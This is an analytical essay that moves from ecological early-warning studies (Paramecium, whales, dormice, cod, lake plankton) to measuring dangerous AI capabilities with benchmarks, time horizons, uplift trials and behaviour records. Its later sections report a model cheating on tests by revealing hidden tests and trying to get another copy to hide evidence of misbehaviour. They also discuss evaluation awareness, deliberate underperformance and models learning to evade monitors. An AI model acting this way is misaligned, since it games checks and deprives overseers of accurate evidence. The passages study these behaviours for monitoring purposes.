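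Cerini and colleagues did not combine the signals into an index, and they report no detection or false alarm rates. Their first method compares the average of ten copper cultures with that of nine controls, which reveals differences that a single culture might hide. They argue, however, that seeing the signals in sequence would reduce false alarms. For example, the cells' speed dropped and then began to level off before abundance fell, so an observer who measured only speed might have concluded that the cells had adapted. A later drop in length would have corrected that impression.

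The argument is reasonable, but the experiment cannot test it because every copper culture collapsed. As with starvation, a test would also need cultures under a harmful but survivable stress. The two cultures that survived the flatworms might have provided a small first check, but the researchers excluded them to avoid mixing changes that precede a collapse with changes that help a population adapt.

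### Gradual and sudden stress

Ecologists call a stress that grows gradually, like the copper, a ramp disturbance, and one that arrives at full strength, like the flatworms, a press disturbance. Cerini and colleagues expected the sequence only under the ramp disturbance, because individuals need time to respond before they die.

The results agree with this. Numbers started to fall as soon as the researchers added the flatworms, and abundance differed clearly from the controls after 3.14 generations. Neither speed nor length showed a clear trend. The coefficient of variation varied widely and rose from the time the flatworms were added, as expected when the mean falls, so it was not an early warning.

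Earlier experiments found that *Paramecium* swims more slowly and becomes rounder when it detects chemical traces of the predatory flatworm. Cerini and colleagues suggest that five flatworms in a small dish ate the cells too quickly for these defences to help.

However, the two treatments differ in more than their speed. Copper damages the cells' feeding, so they run short of energy and shrink. A flatworm eats whole cells and leaves the others well fed, so the survivors might have kept their normal length even if the researchers had added the flatworms one at a time. Separating the two explanations would require testing all four combinations of stress and speed, including a sudden dose of copper and a gradual increase in predators. Until then, the safest reading is that body size and behaviour give warning of stresses that weaken individuals for a while before killing them. Pollution and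 food shortage often weaken individuals first, but hunting may not.

### Falsified lengths and mixed catches

Hunting caused the best-known collapse that researchers have studied with this method outside the laboratory. In 2017 Clements and four co-authors analysed commercial whaling catches from 1900 onwards, looking for falling body size and unusual fluctuations before the collapses of blue, fin, sei and sperm whales. According to the University of Zurich, sperm whales caught in the 1980s were on average four metres shorter than those caught in 1905.

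The often-repeated lead time of 40 years applies to sperm whales. According to the news site Solar Daily, they were detectably shrinking at least 40 years before annual catches plummeted, while blue, fin and sei whales began to shrink a couple of decades before. The whale researchers also reported that combining size with abundance let them use a shorter record and made false warnings less likely.

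These results depend on whalers having reported lengths honestly and on the whales in later catches being comparable to those in earlier ones. *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2018) disputes both assumptions. The Soviet Union hunted illegally on a large scale from 1948 and submitted false lengths and sexes for sperm whales to hide catches of animals below the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. Japan falsified the same data at its shore stations and on its factory ships.

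False reports of this kind make small whales look larger, so they should hide a decline in size, and the true decline might have been even steeper. But the amount of cheating changed over time. If whalers overstate lengths for twenty years and then face stricter inspection, the reported average drops even though the whales have not changed. An analyst who sees only the reported lengths cannot tell that drop from an early warning.

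Changes in where whalers hunted are an equally serious problem. Male sperm whales grow much larger than females, and large males dominated catches in cold waters near the poles. Over time, Southern Hemisphere whaling moved north from the ice edge into waters where females and young animals live. As an illustration, if males in the catch averaged 15 metres and females 11 metres, a fall in the share of males from 90% to 10% would lower the average length by 3.2 metres, even if neither sex got smaller.

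Blue whale catches changed in a similar way in the early 1960s, when whalers in the Southern Hemisphere switched from the large Antarctic blue whale to a smaller subspecies, the pygmy blue whale. Clapham and Ivashchenko add that the reported drop in the length of Antarctic blue whales came after the population had fallen to 1% of its former size. If they are right, the drop came too late to be an early warning.

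The two critics think overhunting probably lowered the average length of whales, and that lengths could give a warning if the data were reliable and analysts interpreted them correctly. Their strongest objections concern sperm and blue whales. A separate assessment found that Japanese length records for fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere were probably largely reliable, with some exceptions. Nobody had assessed the sei whale records in this way at the time, and the Soviet Union had invented some catches of both fin and sei whales to cover up catches of other species.

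The whale researchers, Clements, Blanchard and Nash, responded in the same journal. Their *Reply to ‘Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyses of body size shifts’* (2018) thanks Clapham and Trevor Branch, who had reviewed the criticism, for raising the issues and discussing them at length. Those thanks do not show whether the warnings still appear once the doubtful records are removed. The 40-year lead comes from the species with the worst data, so it should not count as established. The fin whale record, with a lead of perhaps two decades, is the most promising part of the study.

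Fieldworkers who handle live animals can avoid most of these problems. Erhardt, Förschler and Fietz (2025), in *Reduced Body Mass in a Highly Insectivorous Mammal, the Garden Dormouse*, compared dormice they had caught and marked in the northern Black Forest in 2003–2005 and 2018–2021. The species has disappeared from more than half of its former range in recent decades, but this population seemed stable. The researchers report that body mass had fallen and treat this as a possible warning of a later decline.

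They reported the change before any collapse, so their study avoids the problem of choosing records already known to end in one. It can't test the prediction until later surveys show what happened to the population. Two periods are also too few to distinguish a lasting decline in body mass from a few years with little food. In the study of wild animals described earlier, body size did not reliably predict whether populations would persist, which is a reason not to assume that this one will collapse.

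### Signals before a fish stock recovers

Critical slowing down should also appear when a collapsed population approaches a tipping point on its way to recovery. Such a signal would help fisheries managers judge whether a fishing ban is working. After cod collapsed in the Northwest Atlantic in the 1990s, for example, a ban lasted about 30 years with few signs of recovery.

Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, looked for signals of recovery in a computer model of the North Sea that follows the size and abundance of 12 interacting fish species. They applied the historical fishing pressure from 1967 to 2010 and then held it constant until 2040, which kept the simulated cod at a low level for 30 years. After that, they either left the pressure unchanged or reduced it to zero over 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, running each of the six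 scenarios 300 times. All 1,500 simulated cod stocks with reduced fishing recovered, and the 300 with constant fishing did not.

The researchers used four signals: the coefficient of variation and the autoregressive coefficient of the stock's total weight, plus the mean and the spread of body size. Alone or in combination, these give 15 possible indices. They left out the other abundance statistics because these largely duplicate the ones they kept. As in 2016, they standardised each signal against its own past and added the scores with equal weights, but this time they expected body size to rise. The 30 years of constant fishing provided the stable baseline the index needs, and they ignored any warnings during that period.

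The best index combined the autoregressive coefficient with the spread of body size. The table gives its results at the 2σ threshold for the controls and for stocks in the slowest scenario, in which fishing ended over 50 years.

| Rule for counting a warning | Recoveries predicted | False alarms | Normalised metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year above the threshold | 86% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Two or more years in a row | 83% | 7% | 0.76 |

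Requiring the warning signal to last two years in a row nearly halved the false alarms and missed only a few more recoveries. Chance fluctuations seldom last two years, so this is an easy improvement for anyone who uses a running score. Some warnings came more than 40 years before the recovery, but most came much closer to it.

The scores are higher than the 0.55 or so of the best 2016 indices at 2σ, but the task was easier. In the simulations, fishing declined in every stock that recovered and in no others. Fishing removes large fish, so body size changes when the pressure drops, and the strongest signals typically came in the year fishing ended. An index that only detected less fishing would therefore score perfectly, and a manager who had imposed the reduction would learn nothing from it. A more useful test would include stocks that fail to recover after fishing stops, as seemed to happen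 with the Northwest Atlantic cod, but the simulations contain none.

The best combination also differs from the one in 2016. It omits mean size, the most useful signal for starving *Didinium*, and uses the autoregressive coefficient instead of the coefficient of variation. This may reflect real differences between a starving ciliate and a recovering fish. Either way, a manager cannot assume that the best index in one setting will be the best in another.

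Clements and colleagues also applied the 15 indices to survey data from two real cod stocks. The North Sea stock, which scientists thought was recovering, gave warnings in several consecutive years from 2011. The Western Baltic stock, which they thought was not recovering, gave none. The researchers had hoped for this pattern, but the evidence is weak because only three of the 15 indices gave a warning for the North Sea, and those only just passed the threshold. All three included body size, but so do 12 of the 15, so three indices picked at random would all include it almost half the time.

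The warning was not especially early either, since the weight of spawning fish in the North Sea had been rising since 2006, five years before the signal. The baselines covered only about 15 years for the North Sea and nine for the Baltic. In the simulations, the index performed well with more than 20 years of baseline data and poorly with only a few. Clements and colleagues call their simulations a best case because surveys of real fish are much noisier, and they caution that the lack of a signal in the Baltic does not rule out a recovery there.

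### Short and sparse records

Most records of wild populations are shorter than the simulated cod series. Records in the Living Planet Index, a population database, average 10.3 years, with a median of six, according to Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2019) in *Effect of time-series length and resolution on abundance- and trait-based early warning*, the preprint of their 2020 paper on shortened records. They wanted to know how many years a series of counts must cover, and how frequent the counts must be, to give early warning.

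They simulated a population that grows logistically while people harvest it, and raised the harvest at three speeds until the population passed its tipping point. In one version, the harvest takes a fixed fraction c of the population per day. The equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cN

where N is abundance and K is the carrying capacity without harvesting. The population settles at K(1 − c/r) and recovers from small disturbances at the rate r − c. With the simulated r of 0.5 per day and K of 100, a harvest rate of 0.4 leaves 20 individuals and a recovery rate of only 0.1. The tipping point is at c = r. In the other version, the harvest follows a curve that produces a fold bifurcation, but the type of bifurcation made little difference to the results except when the harvest rose quickly.

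The simulations covered only two abundance signals, the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation. Arkilanian and colleagues measured them at intervals from a quarter of a generation to two generations, and recommend at least one count every half generation. For a species with a one-year generation, this means two surveys a year, more than many monitoring programmes carry out. For the slower-breeding bluefin tuna, an annual survey would be enough.

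The results look worse when compared with chance. Any upward trend counted as a detection, and random numbers trend upward about half the time, so a useless signal would miss about 50% of collapses. When the harvest rose quickly, both abundance signals missed about that many in records shorter than ten generations. Half of the records in the Living Planet Index cover six years or less. For species with a generation of a year or more, those records are probably too short for these two signals when conditions worsen quickly.

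Arkilanian and colleagues also thinned the 2016 *Didinium* counts to every second day. Under fast starvation, the share of collapses that the abundance signals missed rose to 90%. That is much worse than chance, so the signals must have fallen in most populations instead of rising. The standard deviation did especially badly, probably because it tends to shrink with the population. Dividing it by the mean, as the coefficient of variation does, would correct for this.

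Adding mean body size made the signals much less sensitive to missing days. With counts every second day, the signals that included size still did better than the abundance signals with daily counts. This suggests that measuring the animals on each survey visit may help more than doubling the number of visits. But the researchers again left out the controls, so they could not count false alarms.

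### Nine lakes without body size

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested early warning signals on long plankton records from nine lakes in Europe, North America, Israel and Japan. Plankton are small organisms that drift in the water, and many of the populations in these records did not collapse. The researchers separated phytoplankton, which live on light, from the zooplankton that graze on them. They used only the density of each genus, not body size, so their study is relevant to the abundance half of the combined method and to the value of pooling data from many species.

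The researchers first had to decide which lakes had passed a tipping point. They counted a change as a critical transition, meaning an abrupt shift at a fold bifurcation, only if plankton density jumped both over time and along a combined scale of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The densities also had to cluster around two levels. Only four of the 18 plankton communities in the nine lakes met these criteria. In some lakes one community passed a tipping point while the other did not. Records alone cannot prove the mechanism, and the researchers describe their classification as a best guess.

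This left 44 series of counts that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The researchers cut the series off before any transition and tested three kinds of method. Univariate signals used one genus at a time. Multivariate signals pooled all the genera in a community, either by averaging their signals or by extracting their main shared pattern. EWSNet is a neural network that a team including three of the lake researchers had trained on simulated series with and without tipping points. For the first two kinds, O'Brien and colleagues tried both a moving window and a running score like the one from 2016, with a 2σ threshold that a signal had to pass at least twice in a row.

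The running score did best overall, correctly classifying 57% of monthly and 67% of yearly series with univariate signals, and 59% and 71% with multivariate signals. Pooling the genera helped only slightly, and the uncertainty intervals for all four figures include 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The researchers had tried 16 ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles and kept whichever worked best for each method on the lakes with transitions, so the results show the methods at their best.

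Overall accuracy does not show how a method fails, so the table separates detections from false alarms. It covers the neural network and the most consistent of the individual signals, a multivariate one that summarises how strongly the plankton densities of the whole community carry over from one count to the next. The network appears twice, once trained on raw data and once on data rescaled to a common range.

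| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms | Normalised metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw data | Monthly | 92% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Neural network, raw data | Yearly | 88% | 94% | −0.06 |
| Neural network, rescaled data | Monthly | 12% | 23% | −0.11 |
| Neural network, rescaled data | Yearly | 8% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Best multivariate signal | Monthly | 62% | 51% | 0.11 |
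| Best multivariate signal | Yearly | 70% | 48% | 0.22 |

The raw-data network gave a warning for almost every lake, and the rescaled one for almost none. The raw-data network had a 92% detection rate, but it also gave false alarms in 80% to 94% of the quiet series. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could still be worth using if missing a transition did far more harm than acting unnecessarily. Even then, it would give a manager little more information than a rule to act everywhere.

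The running score also gave many more false alarms here than in the laboratory. Averaged over the univariate signals, it falsely warned in about 42% of the quiet monthly series, compared with about 10% of the 2016 controls at the same threshold. This is probably because the lake records were long, some with more than 300 monthly values. Sums of several abundance statistics gave fewer false alarms but detected only about half of the transitions.

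The lake study may understate how well the signals work. O'Brien and colleagues tested each genus as if it should show slowing before its whole community changed, but in theory only some species may slow down, and the rest may give no signal. Finding out which species to watch requires a mathematical model of the lake, which most managers don't have, so this objection doesn't help someone who has only the counts.

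O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the classic signals are a poor general tool, because many abrupt changes in lakes are not critical transitions. They recommend measures of stability that do not assume a tipping point, such as estimates of how strongly each species responds to changes in the others. They also think managers should monitor several parts of a lake and its likely environmental drivers. Their results show that the choice of extra measurements matters, since pooling more plankton counts hardly improved the warnings. Nobody in this comparison measured cell size, so it is unknown whether that would have done better.

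## Which measurements of AI systems are different in kind

Pooling more plankton counts hardly improved the warnings from the lakes, and pooling more AI tests could help just as little. People who monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research or helping a novice make a biological weapon, have many measurements to choose from. Before combining them, they need to know which ones provide the same information.

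Two signals differ in kind if they respond to the approaching danger through different mechanisms and their errors have different causes. Lag-1 autocorrelation and the autoregressive coefficient meet neither condition. Mean body size and lag-1 autocorrelation meet the first, but in the 2016 experiment they only partly met the second, because both came from the same daily samples.

The table applies the test to the main measurements of AI systems.

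| Measurement | What makes it rise | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Models solve more test questions | Leaked answers, training aimed at the tests, tests that have become too easy |
| Time horizon | Models solve checkable tasks that take people longer | Too few long tasks, uncertain human times, cheating |
| Uplift trial | People achieve more with a model than without one | Few participants, outdated models |
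| Share of real research | Staff hand more of their work to models | Subjective ratings, changing habits |
| Records of behaviour | Models break rules in tests or in use | Patchy monitoring, models that recognise a test |

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index pools benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. A plain average would not work, because no model has taken every benchmark and the older ones are too easy for new models. Epoch AI therefore borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

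score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). To get from 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2.77/α capability points, which is about 35 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

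A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can share a scale even if they were never given the same test. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The *Didinium* index weighted every signal equally, whereas the ECI is fitted to data to estimate how informative each benchmark is. But the ECI has only one C for each model, so if a model does much better on one benchmark than its C predicts, the method treats the difference as noise. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. A model trained intensively in virology could therefore become dangerous while its ECI stayed average.

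### One factor or several

How much the index loses depends on how much benchmarks differ. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings were almost as similar across categories as within them.

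Factor analysis estimates how few underlying quantities could reproduce the whole table of scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an Epoch AI post, reports that the first component captured about half of the variance and that a second was borderline significant. Epoch AI filled gaps in the table with scores from similar models, which may have inflated the first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, but two more explained more than factors from random data would.

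By contrast, *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found that tests of maths, common sense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) seemed to measure different abilities. On its reasoning benchmarks, a model's score typically deviated by about 12 percentage points from what its overall strength and the benchmark's difficulty predicted, while the models' overall strengths differed by only about 6 points.

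These results may differ because the researchers compared different sets of models. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models span many release dates, since a 2025 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test. Two unrelated abilities would correlate strongly if developers improved both every year, just as a shared trend makes neighbouring counts in a declining population look alike. A large first factor may therefore partly reflect when the models were released.

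The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is small, with positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software over many steps and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on this kind of work and its models improved less elsewhere.

The common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and the difference matters for early warning. In a deep world, one underlying ability drives everything, so a dangerous ability should rise along with the general index. In a contingent world, developers train many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, and a dangerous one could move ahead of the index or stay behind it. The benchmark data look much the same in both cases. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,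 2026) similarly argues that the psychological term "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities.

Pooling 41 benchmarks is only partly like counting autocorrelation three times. Benchmarks contain different questions, so a badly written question in one does not affect the others, and pooling them removes some noise. But leaked answers, training aimed at tests and a preference for tasks that a program can mark may affect nearly all of them. If half of the error variance were common to all 41, the formula for correlated signals implies that together they would separate safe from dangerous models only 1.4 times as well as one benchmark does.

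In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its pooled index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Fable on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, after excluding nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. Which model ranks higher depends on the choice of tasks, and the ranking is not evidence that either has crossed a dangerous threshold.

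### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, proposed a different unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time humans typically need, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long a human expert takes for each task. They then let the model attempt the tasks and fit a logistic curve that predicts its success from the human time. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

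p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to be 1/4. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about two hours or less.

METR measures time horizons, which are expressed in human hours, in nearly the same way as benchmark scores are measured. A model works on tasks in a controlled environment, and the testers check the result automatically. The horizons and the ECI, an index that pools benchmark scores, also move together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four months usually associated with METR's chart. Epoch AI reports that growth in both measures sped up in 2024, by 90% for the ECI and 40%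 for the horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, also relates the index to METR's horizons. According to chrisg777's notes on the paper, the index fits the horizons better than the median single benchmark, which had an R² of 0.62. Some benchmarks did better than the index, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their advantage was probably noise.

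Time horizons differ in kind mainly in their errors, because they depend on estimates of how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

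An error shared by all the human times affects the trend less than it affects the horizons. If every time estimate were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the usual difference between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend would still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest.

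The method also has an upper limit, because testers can estimate a horizon only if they have both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. When a model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few failures on the longest tasks. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks it used through mid-2026.

In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task, for example by submitting code that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

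| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, changing the scoring rule made as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

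This is a measurement fault, since the model's ability was the same under every rule. To judge that ability, METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was a reasonable way to rule out 270 hours. But scores supplied by the developer are weaker confirmation than they seem, because a model that cheats on METR's tasks might also cheat on other automatically marked tests. The cheating was new information about the model's behaviour, but not about how long a task it could complete.

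In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

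This disagreement probably reflects a real difference between the tasks. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and maths problems because a program can check each answer. No program can tell whether a research question is good, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over. The tasks scored by people also differ more in kind from the original ones, since a model cannot raise its score by finding a hidden test. One weakness is that a different group of researchers might have rated the ideas more generously.

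### A trial with novices

Benchmarks and horizons mostly measure a model working alone, but someone who wants to misuse it still has to act on its advice. Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing what they achieve. The result depends partly on human skill, patience and clumsiness, so the mechanism differs from a benchmark's. The errors differ too, because leaked test answers can inflate a benchmark score but cannot make a novice better at laboratory work.

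Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in biology with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). One more success in the group with a model would have made the two rates nearly equal.

So few people succeeded that the 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The models could have cut a novice's chances to a fifth or nearly tripled them, so the result does not show that the models were useless. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Comparing intermediate steps, which more people complete, would be more sensitive.

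If a model answers biology questions well but novices do no better with it, the likely explanation is that the task takes more than correct answers. The trial is consistent with that explanation but too small to establish it, though it could rule out a very large benefit, such as a completion rate of 30%. Its results also don't cover later models. A trial takes months to prepare and run, and developers now release several models in that time, so by the end of 2026 the models it tested were more than a year out of date. Uplift trials are good for checking what the results of cheaper tests mean, but they are too slow to be the only early warning.

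### The share of real research

Another way to measure a model is by the work its developer gives it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. This measure depends on whether staff trust a model with whole pieces of work, not on test results. It also has different sources of error than a test. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and overly generous ratings could raise the share without any change in the work. Staff might also hand over more because managers encourage it.

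Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true, because if Claude did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if experiments have to wait for computing power. If Claude's share of the work rose with little change in pace, that would suggest that something other than labour limits progress.

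Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains that METR independently compared how fast Anthropic's internal index of test scores rose before and after October 2025. In its report of 5 November, METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure measures growth in test scores and does not mean that each researcher works twice as fast. The interval extends well below 2, so the estimate does not clearly contradict Anthropic's earlier finding.

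Which models METR included also mattered. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when the data included unreleased models. The public record is an incomplete sample here, like a fishing survey whose net misses the largest fish. METR concluded that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. Anthropic redacted some of METR's most important evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

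Some estimates are based on output or opinion instead. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers produce more than twice as much overall. His result depends on code being as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. A model that writes longer programs for the same job would increase the amount of merged code without adding any research.

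Surveys of staff have other weaknesses. METR (2026) found that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, such as how much AI speeds them up, but still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. A survey and a code count err for different reasons, so agreement between them would be informative, but both come from the same company and neither has a control group.

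The widest disagreement of the year was between benchmark forecasts and performance in daily work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths. By Naam's reading, the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and tool failures, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. In September, Naam read OpenAI's data for January to July as flat, and in November he wrote that the 80% horizon had grown much more slowly since June than forecast.

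Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR's times are how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who knows the codebase may be up to ten times faster. A 160-minute task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. This could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained.

The rest may be real, because requests at work are often vague and success depends on whether a colleague can use the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard it expects of employees. This supports Naam's claim that high scores overstate what models can do unaided in a workplace.

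His claim that progress is slow has weaker support, because people choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of ten-minute tasks, and its successor could succeed at 90% of the same tasks. If staff notice the improvement and start giving it harder ten-minute tasks, the recorded rate could stay at 80%. METR names such selection effects as a typical weakness of data from everyday use. OpenAI could check for them by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks. Until then, a flat success rate does not show whether the models have stopped improving at real research.

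### What models do as opposed to what they can do

Records of behaviour measure something that no capability score does, because a model capable of breaking into a computer might never try, even if a less capable one often does. These records include failures in safety tests, incidents in ordinary use such as a model ignoring a restriction, and Sol's cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and OpenAI's monitoring had recorded attempts by Sol to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

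Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort all these records. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass safety evaluations and misbehave later. One that deliberately underperforms in tests will score lower on benchmarks and time horizons. Evaluation awareness can therefore produce the same error in measurements that otherwise have little in common, so a high rate of it is a reason to trust them all less. It is less of a problem for incident records from ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

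The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a model and how closely they monitor it. If use triples and better monitoring doubles the share of incidents that staff notice, reports rise sixfold with no change in the model. Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use, such as the number of tasks, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss. A developer could estimate the misses by planting known violations in its logs and counting how many its monitors find.

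When measurements of behaviour and capability disagree, usually neither is faulty. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models in ability, yet its visible misconduct was unusually frequent. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct. It would worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in visible misconduct could then mislead observers, as falling variance can before some population collapses. According to METR, tests before release cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misconduct better, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

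## Attempts to combine AI warning signals, and how they could be tested

Forecasters and AI companies already combine different measurements of AI systems, but they rely on judgement, whereas Clements and Ozgul used a fixed formula. The forecasters come closer to using a formula than the companies do.

### Three anchors for one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) an automated coder needs, and their model predicts when a company will have that much.

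*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two "anchors" to the estimate, which at first relied on METR's time horizons alone. The new anchors are the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster its programmers work with AI than without. By late November 2026 the AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast.

| Anchor | What the forecasters extrapolate | Level that stands for an automated coder |
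|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time | One year of human work (Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| Coding uplift | The speed-up minus 1 | A 20-fold speed-up (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue as a function of the ECI | A revenue level that the forecasters guess |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives doubling times for the time horizon of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

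The result also depends on whether the doublings speed up or slow down. Suppose the horizon has to double nine more times and the next doubling takes four months. The wait is 36 months if every doubling takes four months, about 25 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 54 months if each takes 10% more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the AI Futures model's date from 2028 to 2049.

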